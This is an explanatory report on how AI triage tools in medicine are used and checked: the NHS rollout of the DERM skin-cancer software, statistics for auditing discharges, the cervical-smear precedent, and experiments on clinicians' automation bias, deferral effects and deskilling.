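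In March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical said that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covered the use of Transpara to rule out cancer without a reader. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that research published up to 2025 supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. AITIC, published after that cut-off, strengthens the case for leaving low-risk images unread, but it could do so only because two radiologists read all 19,917 of them. A programme that adopted the strategy would stop those readings. Unless it kept an audit sample, it would have to wait for interval cancers to learn whether its own rate of missed cancers was still near 5.5 per 10,000.

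## A skin-cancer service that discharges patients, and how discharges can be checked

In the Córdoba trial, radiologists read every image that the software had cleared. Some English hospitals now let software clear patients with suspected skin cancer without that check. The program, DERM, is made by the London company Skin Analytics. It went live across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England in October 2026 and discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*.

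### How DERM routes a patient

A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, where a photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM gives the lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma (which causes most skin-cancer deaths), squamous cell carcinoma (SCC) and basal cell carcinoma (BCC). Three are pre-cancers or unusual moles, and the last is "benign". Patients whose lesions are labelled benign leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for, and an NHS dermatologist reviews all other lesions, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use.

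DERM outputs the most dangerous label that crosses its threshold, even if another label is more likely. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) gives the example of a lesion that is probably a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis but also crosses the threshold for melanoma, so DERM labels it melanoma. The company set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and SCCs, and 90% of BCCs and pre-cancers. These targets serve the same purpose as the penalty for a miss in Chow's rule.

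Staff send about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway straight to a dermatologist, bypassing DERM, because they are ulcerated, too big for the lens, hidden by hair or a tattoo, on the palms, soles or genitals, or under a nail.

At first, a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics also checked every case labelled benign, a step called a "second read". NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for a three-year trial period, with or without a second read, and left its recommendations unchanged when it reviewed them in March 2026. NHS England's response, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to drop it once they trust their own set-up.

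The exception is patients with black or brown skin, who should get a human review throughout the three years. DERM has reportedly missed no cancers in this group, but it has assessed very few. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types, and only one was a BCC. Melanoma on dark skin also tends to grow on the palms, soles and nail beds, which DERM doesn't assess.

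### Which cancers it missed

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) has the fullest public count, covering 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| DERM said melanoma | 776 | 5,973 |
| DERM said something else | 59 | 26,885 |

The analysts judged safety mainly by negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are right, which was 99.8% for DERM. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 92.9%, so it labelled about one melanoma in 14 as something else.

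DERM labelled 19 of the 59 melanomas as another suspicious lesion, usually SCC, so those patients would have seen a dermatologist instead of being discharged straight away. It labelled the other 40, or 4.8% of all the melanomas, as benign. Of these 40, 25 were melanoma in situ or lentigo maligna, early forms confined to the top layer of the skin. Ten were superficial spreading melanomas, one was nodular, and four are classed as "other" in the report.

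Newer figures are better. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers December 2023 to November 2025 and reports a sensitivity of 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for SCC and 97.9% for BCC. Those percentages imply that about 59 of 1,889 melanomas, 44 of 2,334 SCCs and 114 of 5,420 BCCs were missed. The NPV was 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. All the researchers work for Skin Analytics.

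### Why 99.8% says little about missed cancers

NPV answers a cleared patient's question, "what is the chance that I have melanoma anyway?" In the NHS England data that was about one in 450. When the disease is rare, that chance is small even if sensitivity is poor:

**share of negatives that are wrong = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ share of lesions called negative**

Here that is 2.48% × 7.1% ÷ 80%, or 0.22%. Because only 2.48% of the lesions were melanomas, the result is small almost regardless of what share of them the program misses. Even a program that called every lesion "not melanoma" would have an NPV of 97.5%.

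NHS England's analysts propose an NPV of 99% as the safety standard for such software, based on two studies in which dermatologists, examining 1,714 lesions in person, had a pooled NPV of 98.9%. With the same 26,885 correct negatives, DERM could have missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, nearly a third, and still met the standard. NICE's committee took a better approach by treating sensitivity for cancer as at least as important as the ability to recognise harmless lesions.

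Another problem with the 99.8% is that its denominator includes lesions that DERM labelled SCC, BCC or pre-cancer, which it would have sent to a dermatologist. In Thomas and colleagues' data on the newer of two DERM versions, 68% of the lesions not labelled melanoma were labelled benign. If the same share applied here, DERM cleared about 18,300 lesions, and the 40 melanomas among them are a rate of roughly 22 per 10,000, compared with a known rate of 5.5 per 10,000 in Córdoba's unread mammograms.

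### How the missed cancers came to light

Nobody can count a missed melanoma until someone doubts the discharge and takes a biopsy. When every discharge had a second read, the second reader was usually the first person who could do this.

Thomas and colleagues describe what these readers found at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. With the first version of DERM, the readers overturned 583 of 1,561 discharges, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. With the second version, they overturned 734 of 1,783 and found no cancer. Thomas and colleagues, who were all employees or advisers of Skin Analytics, concluded that hospitals could safely remove the second read.

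The 1,783 cases were too few to support that conclusion. By the rule of three, finding none among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per 10,000.

The zero may also be wrong. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on the study, noticed that recorded cancers fell from 15.9% of all cases to 8.0% in Birmingham when the new version came in, and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software can't change how many patients arrive with cancer. They suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers stopped collecting data, so their cancers weren't counted. The NHS England data fit this. The data begin in April 2022, the month of the switch, and contain 40 melanomas labelled benign, though they also cover more hospitals and a longer period.

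McLauchlan and colleagues gave every lesion a second read to avoid verification bias, which arises when researchers check some results more carefully than others. The second read only partly solves the problem, because the "true" diagnosis for a lesion judged benign and never biopsied was a dermatologist's opinion. If DERM and the dermatologist both judged a melanoma benign, it was counted as a correct clearance. In the service that NHS England described in 2024, the second readers could also see DERM's label, so they may have leaned towards agreeing with it. And 22.5% of the lesions had no recorded outcome. The real sensitivity is probably somewhat below the published figures.

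NHS England's analysts found 24 lesions that returned after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. They included one melanoma, four SCCs and six BCCs, which were found only because the patients came back. Some may have become cancerous between the two assessments, since seven of the 24 lesions were biopsied both times and the first biopsy looked benign. The average gap was 16 months. Thomas and colleagues counted a returning cancer as a miss by the service only if it came back within six months, which would exclude a typical case.

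### What the second read is worth

The reviewers who assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a human review would raise this to about 98%. Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 patients and clears 3,000 of them, in line with NHS England's estimate of 30%, and that 6% of the 10,000 have cancer, as on the urgent pathway generally. The second reader would review the 3,000 cleared cases and find 18 more cancers, about one in every 170 cases. At the company's price of £17 a case, finding each extra cancer would cost about £2,800. At seven minutes a review, the average for hospital consultants in the 2024 report, it would take about 20 hours, compared with the 72 hours it took to find a cancer among Córdoba's unread mammograms.

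The larger burden is the hospital work that follows the second read. At the rate in Thomas and colleagues' second period, the second reader would overturn about 1,200 of the 3,000 discharges, and hospital dermatologists would have to review those patients, nearly all of them healthy. The hospitals bought DERM to avoid this work. Many of the 18 cancers would be BCCs, which rarely spread. The case for keeping a universal second read therefore rests mostly on melanoma and SCC, and it is weaker than it looks from the £2,800 alone.

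### What an audit sample can show

A hospital that drops the second read can still have dermatologists review an audit sample, but the rarer the errors are, the more likely the sample is to contain none. At 5.5 errors per 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 58% chance of including no errors (0.99945 to the power of 1,000). The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, and for error rates of 10 and 50 per 10,000, which correspond to McLauchlan and colleagues' NPVs for melanoma and for all skin cancers.

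| Cases in the audit | No errors at 5.5 per 10,000 | No errors at 10 per 10,000 | No errors at 50 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 70% | 52% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 37% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 19% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5,400 | 5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

A hospital would need to audit about 5,400 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one error at the lowest rate. If its auditors recognise only 80% of the errors they review, it would need 6,800. It also can't estimate the error rate well from one error. To have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 5.5 to 11 per 10,000, it would need to audit roughly 20,000 cases, about as many as went unread in the Córdoba trial.

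NHS England's 2024 report includes a worked example of an audit, which its analysts offer as a starting point rather than a rule. Dermatologists would review 660 cleared lesions every three to six months, enough to detect a fall in NPV from 99.8% to below 99%. The audit would raise the alarm very late, because under the statistical test the analysts describe, reviewers would have to find about 13 missed melanomas among the 660, compared with the one or two expected at the current rate. If the number of missed melanomas doubled, NPV would fall only to 99.6%, and the audit would almost certainly not detect the change.

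The analysts simulated falls to 98%, 97% and 96%. Clearing every lesion unseen gives 97.5%, so at the present prevalence DERM could fall to 97% or 96% only by doing worse than that. If DERM kept clearing the same share of lesions, even the fall to 98% would mean missing about 540 of the 835 melanomas. Audits every three months took 109 days on average to detect the fall to 98%, and audits every six months took 280. An audit like this would reveal a collapse, such as a camera fault that made most melanomas look benign, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether DERM misses 3% of melanomas or 10%.

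Pooling cases across trusts helps, because 18 trusts that each review 300 cases have 5,400 in total. But a problem at one hospital, such as a bad lens, can go unnoticed in a pooled sample. NHS England also left open whether the manufacturer, the hospital, a central body or an outside auditor should run the audits.

### Looking where errors are likelier

An audit can find more errors per case reviewed if auditors don't choose the cases at random. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) lists random spot checks, checks weighted towards riskier types of case, and checks that staff request when they suspect a problem. To find riskier cases, auditors can run a second model and review the cases on which the two models disagree.

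Suppose 20,000 cleared cases contain 11 silent errors, and a second model disagrees with the first on 1,000 cases, including seven of the 11. A dermatologist who spent a week reviewing those 1,000 cases would find seven errors, while reviewing a random 1,000 would turn up one about half the time. Reviewing the disagreements is therefore a much better way to protect patients.

But it gives a biased estimate of the error rate. Seven in 1,000 is much too high for the service as a whole, and seven in 20,000 is too low because it leaves out the four errors that both models made, which are likely to be the most typical-looking cases.

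The hospital can correct for this by also sampling the cases on which the models agree. If it reviews 1,000 of those 19,000 cases, it counts each error it finds as 19. But there is an 81% chance that the sample contains none of the four errors, which gives an estimate of seven errors in total. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 26. The estimate is correct on average, but it will be far off in any particular year.

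Monitoring DERM's outputs takes even less work. A hospital can count how many lesions DERM calls benign each week and investigate if the share changes. Lundström and Lindvall note that this check fails when images change in a way that makes the software less accurate but doesn't change the mix of outputs.

### Waiting for the cancers to appear

The other approach is to follow up with patients after discharge. One of the hospitals in NHS England's report planned to text patients six months after discharge and ask whether they had any concerns. This is cheap and could help find some cancers earlier, but it is a biased measure of errors because it favours patients who answer texts and lesions that visibly change. A slow-growing melanoma on someone's back may not have bothered anyone after six months, and the hospital can't distinguish a patient who doesn't reply from one who is well. Calling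 everyone back for a second examination would remove much of this bias, but it would also remove most of the saving from discharging them.

Hospitals can search their own records for returning patients, as both DERM studies did, but this misses anyone who moved or came back by another route. In 2018, 37% of skin cancers in England were found outside the urgent pathway, many through routine referrals, so a search confined to that pathway could miss a large share of the errors.

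Linking discharged patients' records to the national cancer registry solves this, since the registry records a diagnosis wherever the patient received it. Linkage also takes no dermatologists' time and covers every discharge rather than a sample. Like a count of interval cancers, though, it can undercount or overcount missed cancers. Short follow-up leaves out cancers that have yet to be diagnosed. Long follow-up includes melanomas that began after the discharge or on another part of the body. These look like misses unless someone compares them with the old photograph.

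Registry data also arrive late. If most patients with missed cancers take about 16 months to return, the hospital will only learn in two years how this year's software performed, perhaps after the company has replaced it. A small random audit could detect sudden failures and registry linkage could measure the long-run rate of missed cancers, so each would make up for the other's main weakness. Neither published study of DERM reports a registry linkage.

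### The precedent of cervical smears

Laboratories faced the same problem decades ago with cervical smears, slides of cells that technicians check for early signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, a technician may read dozens a day, and nobody rechecks a slide called negative unless a rule requires it.

The United States made such a rule after newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 and the regulations that followed, a laboratory must have a second person rescreen at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative before it reports the results. These must include some cases chosen at random and some from women at high risk. Random rescreening can catch only about a tenth of the missed slides, so it is more useful for checking technicians than for protecting patients. When a woman has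 a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative smears from the past five years. This is a small version of registry linkage that starts from the cases where an error is most likely.

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed a machine called AutoPap to read Pap smear slides first. It scored each slide and could clear up to a quarter of them without anyone looking at them. When technicians passed slides as normal, it picked at least 15% of those for a second look. In the approval trial of about 25,000 slides, laboratories found at least as many abnormal smears with AutoPap as they did by hand.

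MAVARIC, a later British trial published in 2011, was less favourable. It included more than 70,000 women in Manchester and compared manual reading with reading assisted by AutoPap's successor or a rival machine. Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive for the abnormalities that usually need treatment. Among women attending routine screening, the "no further review" slides, which no person would read, would have accounted for less than 1% of those abnormalities. So most of the loss seems to have come from slides that a person did examine, looking at the areas the machine selected.

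Machines that clear smears automatically became less widely used than machines that pick out areas of each slide for a technician to check. With the second kind, a person sees some of every slide. Many countries have since changed the test. England now tests samples first for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and examines the cells only if the virus is present. A chemical test therefore clears most women without anyone looking at their cells.

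### Who watches after launch, and who answers for a miss

The manufacturer has to monitor DERM under medical-device rules, and NICE has made evidence collection a condition of its use. Other clinical AI may get less attention. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This doesn't show that oversight vanished, as Yesil concludes, because a hospital may monitor a system without writing about it. The lack of any such description is still a poor sign, since a research team with a working scheme would have good reason to describe it.

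According to NHS England's 2024 report, liability for a cancer missed when DERM is used depends on who reviewed the case. If a contracted dermatologist agreed to the discharge, the dermatologist's personal insurance covers that decision. The hospital is liable for patients its own staff assessed. If DERM discharged the patient with no human review, Skin Analytics' insurance is responsible. No legal disputes had tested this arrangement when the report came out.

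Removing the second read therefore moves liability from a doctor to the company, which gives the company a reasonable incentive to keep the software accurate. But the company also runs much of the process that decides what counts as the software's mistake. For each known miss, a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert reviews the case and assigns a cause, such as an unusual presentation, a poor choice of lesion or a failure of the AI. Thomas and colleagues report that DERM labelled two deposits of melanoma under the skin as benign, and that the panel judged them unsuitable for the service. That judgement may well be correct, since the surface of the skin looked normal, but it also attributes the error to whoever took the photograph instead of the software.

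The NHS pathway asks patients to sign a consent form under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made entirely by computer. If a patient refuses, a dermatologist reviews the case.

The European Union's AI Act requires more, at least on paper. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside certification, as DERM does to be sold in the EU. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to monitor the system's performance.

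These rules do not require a person to review each case. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a hospital could plausibly comply by training a supervisor, keeping logs and auditing samples.

The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

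## What clinicians do when the AI defers to them

A system that defers the right cases still depends on clinicians to decide them well. Researchers usually estimate how well clinicians will do from old records of decisions made without knowledge of the AI, as in the tests of CoDoC. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians decide the same way when they know that an AI has declined to answer.

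### A study of 259 clinicians

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

Each clinician worked through nine online cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, for which the standard treatment is antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid); and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the true diagnoses.

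The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model used the patient's X-ray and records to score each disease from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the disease was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see only some. In place of each missing score, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, they had to confirm that this message implied nothing about whether the patient had the disease.

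The researchers decided when the system would defer by checking the model's predictions against the known diagnoses, rather than by using a confidence score. Of the 135 predictions (three for each of 45 patients), they withheld 28, only about three of which were right. The 107 predictions shown to clinicians were 91% accurate, so about ten were wrong. No real system could choose this well, because it wouldn't know the diagnoses. But the design rules out a poor choice of cases as the reason if clinicians did badly on the deferred decisions.

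Clinicians still made every decision in this study, so it had no accepted cases in the usual sense. It measures only what clinicians do when the AI defers to them.

### Fewer false alarms, but more untreated patients

The table covers only the 28 affected predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the column without AI.

| | No AI | AI output shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
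| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment false positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Treatment false negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The middle column shows automation bias. When clinicians saw the outputs, nearly all of which were wrong, their treatment accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, and they overtreated and undertreated more often.

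Withholding the outputs fixed only the overtreatment. Clinicians without AI failed to treat 31% of the diseases that needed treatment. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat 42%, about the same as those who saw the wrong outputs. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients, since delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can be serious.

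The evidence for this is moderately good. The rise from 31% to 42% is significant at the 5% level, but the main outcome the researchers chose in advance was diagnostic accuracy, which deferral restored almost completely. Diagnostic false negatives also rose, from 39% to 46%, but not significantly. Diagnostic false positives fell by the same amount, so the message may have made clinicians more inclined to say no.

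Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain some of the difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because they became more accurate on the other 107 predictions in the later cases, though there they had mostly correct AI outputs to help them. The researchers compared each AI group only with the cases without AI, and they don't report testing whether accuracy was really higher with deferral (55%) than with wrong outputs shown (50%).

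### Who was affected, and why

Jabbour and colleagues also looked at subgroups but did not test for significance because the groups were too small. Wrong outputs reduced treatment accuracy by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 points among physicians. Deferral recovered 13 of the 18 points for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but only two of the 10 for physicians. With deferral, both groups still missed more treatments than they had without AI, by 10 and 11 points.

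Results varied more with earlier use of AI. Among the 181 clinicians who reported no earlier use, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had used it, the rate was only two points higher. The survey question used the phrase "a clinical decision support tool", which could include much older kinds of software. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason for its better results.

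The researchers offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Suppose the model scores heart failure at 85 and COPD at 20, and defers on pneumonia. A clinician might take the missing score as a sign that the model had found no pneumonia, despite having confirmed earlier that a missing score doesn't mean this. Or the clinician might think of heart failure first because its score is on the screen, prescribe diuretics and never properly consider antibiotics. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely because it comes to mind easily. An experiment in which the model deferred on all three diseases could help distinguish the two explanations, because there would be no other score to draw the clinician's attention.

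Clinicians answering an online survey for a $50 gift card may take less care than they would at a bedside. They also can't examine the patient again, ask a colleague or see whether a treatment is working. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more practice with the tool might have reduced the problem. But training doesn't always prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

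### How far a simulation would have been out

A typical simulation combines AI outputs with clinicians' opinions that researchers collected separately. When the system defers, the simulation uses the opinion the clinician gave without AI. It therefore takes the reviewer error rate in the formula for total errors from clinicians working without AI and applies it to clinicians reviewing cases that an AI has deferred to them.

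The results from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the resulting error. With the deferral system, clinicians treated correctly in 83% of decisions on the 107 predictions they could see and 55% on the 28 that were hidden, for an overall accuracy of about 77%. A simulation would assume 62% on the hidden predictions, the figure without AI, and so predict about 79% overall. By the same calculation, overall accuracy was 75% when clinicians saw every output and 73% when they had no AI.

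The deferral system probably still beat both alternatives on overall accuracy, but the simulation would have overstated its advantage over unaided clinicians by about a third, at 5.5 percentage points instead of 4.1. The simulation would have been further off on the errors that matter most. Among the deferred decisions, it would have predicted that clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments, when they actually missed 42.

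Such a mistake can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong threshold. When clinicians are only slightly more accurate than the AI, a modest drop in their accuracy would make deferral harmful.

### A wildlife task in which the message helped

In an earlier experiment, telling people about a deferral made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many of the animals were distant or camouflaged. Each person judged 80 images that an AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI was right about exactly half.

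With each image, people saw the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred, both, or neither. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone gave the best results, significantly better than no information. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Clinicians in the respiratory study also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, but they did not become more accurate.

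The number of questions is one likely reason for the difference. The wildlife task had only one question, which the AI either answered or left open, so no other answer could distract people. The respiratory patients had three possible diseases, and a clinician could treat one and overlook another. The wildlife results also cover only overall accuracy. Because the set of images was balanced, that measure could have hidden a shift towards answering "no animal", with more missed animals offset by fewer false alarms.

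Showing the AI's prediction reduced accuracy, even though it was right as often as it was wrong. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. When the AI was right, people tended to agree with it even without seeing its prediction, so showing it changed few answers. Seeing a prediction also increased agreement with it more when people were unsure (11.6 points) than when they were confident (4.5 points). People are likely to be unsure about deferred cases, so showing the AI's best guess alongside a deferral invites automation bias in the cases where that bias is strongest.

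Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold in other settings. When two wildlife experts took the same survey, the deferral message helped both, but the effects of the different combinations were not quite the same.

### Whether doctors notice that an AI is failing

A randomised study of heart sounds suggests that many doctors who work with an AI would not notice when it becomes unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

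Participants were told beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants followed wrong advice 42% of the time. In the second and third blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they were correcting some of its mistakes, but they were less accurate than participants had been unaided.

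When asked afterwards, only six of the 48 said they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. Eighteen said so when the researchers asked specifically about changes in the system.

The early decline would have been hard to spot. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, independently of the AI, would disagree with it on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings and 4.4 of the next ten. A difference of two disagreements could easily be due to chance. But in the last block, the same doctor would disagree on eight recordings out of ten.

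Schlicker and colleagues also tested a popular remedy for automation bias, which is to make doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. Half the participants gave a classification first and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case for themselves.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the participants who did so were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer from the start (65%). The accuracy of their first answers had stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so they must have changed many right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers think the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

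With 24 people in each group, the gap between 52% and 65% is uncertain. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused participants, so the study can't show how much of the final drop came from the AI's answers. Real failures may be slower or affect only some patients, which would make them harder to detect.

The participants in this study saw the AI's answer to every case and could compare it with their own. Clinicians who receive only deferred cases would have even less chance to notice a failure.

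### Mistakes left in discharge summaries

Doctors may also catch one kind of AI mistake and miss another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint about a children's emergency department where a language model drafted some of the discharge summaries for families and other doctors. The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117, of whom 58 had a summary drafted by the model. A doctor reviewed each draft before signing it.

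| Type of mistake | In the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

A doctor who remembers the patient may notice a false statement, but is more likely to overlook a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it looks like ordinary medical language. In a hypothetical example, a model expands "RA" in an emergency note to "rheumatoid arthritis" when the writer meant "room air".

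Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would conclude that they were reviewing carefully. It would have to compare the drafts and final summaries with the patients' records to find the 20 mistakes that remained. None of the discrepancies in the final summaries was rated as serious, but by the rule of three, 58 summaries are too few to rule out a serious error in as many as one in 20.

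Omissions may be even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of speech software for clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that missing information was especially difficult to spot. A reviewer can check a false sentence against the record, but has to think of what should have been there to find an omission. The clinicians who left out antibiotics or diuretics after a deferral may have had a similar difficulty.

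### How much time deferred cases take

The time that reviewers need is a simple product:

**reviewer time = deferral rate × number of cases × time per deferred case**

The clinic in the first example deferred 20% of its 10,000 cases. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 0.2 × 10,000 × 3 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. Reading all 10,000 at the same speed would take 500 hours, so deferral seems to save 80% of the work.

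That overstates the saving, because the accepted cases are mostly easy ones that probably take less time to read, as the mammograms tagged normal did in PRAIM. If the clinic's 8,000 accepted cases took a minute each, reading every case would take 233 hours, and deferral would save 57% of that time.

Bondi and colleagues similarly overestimate the time saved by deferral for the Serengeti images. They calculate that deferring 1% of a month's 109,000 images would cut the work from 302 hours to three. They get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image, but they estimate that an easy image takes one second, which would make the total without deferral about 33 hours.

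The deferral rate can also change after a hospital has planned its staffing. If a new scanner raised the clinic's rate from 20% to 30%, reviewers would need 150 hours. If they still had only 100, they would have to cut each review from three minutes to two or let a queue build up. Either could harm patients, and the extra deferrals would come when the clinic most needed careful reviews, because the model would be processing unfamiliar images.

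An AI draft doesn't reliably shorten a clinician's review. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who edited AI drafts of discharge summaries finished about a minute sooner than doctors who wrote their own. The difference was not statistically significant, and referrals took longer with the AI.

### Receiving only the hard cases

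Clinicians tend to do worse on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In the respiratory study, their treatment accuracy without AI was 76% where the model's predictions were mostly right and 62% where they were mostly wrong. People in the wildlife task correctly classified 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

A hospital that judges reviewers by their average performance will therefore expect too much of them on deferred cases. Across all 135 predictions in the respiratory study, unaided clinicians made about 27 treatment errors per 100 decisions. On the 28 predictions that the system would defer, they made 38 per 100, and 45 per 100 when they knew that the system had deferred. The difficulty of the cases accounted for more of the increase than the change in clinicians' behaviour, whose effect on overall accuracy was not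 statistically significant.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of reading only hard cases all day. The clinicians in the respiratory study saw a mix of cases and took about 20 minutes to finish the survey. The wildlife volunteers saw only deferred images, but they worked for less than half an hour and weren't told that the images had been deferred. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and a reviewer with a long queue of ambiguous scans could face all three.

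### Loss of skill

Clinicians who leave part of their work to an AI may get worse at doing it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors remove adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

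Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with declines in several centres and among most of the doctors. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected at most a small effect, because every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

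A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline, because the patients, the workload or the doctors' attention might have changed between the two periods for other reasons. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skills but searched less carefully because they had become used to having help. That could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

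A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

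| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval, so the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss that large.

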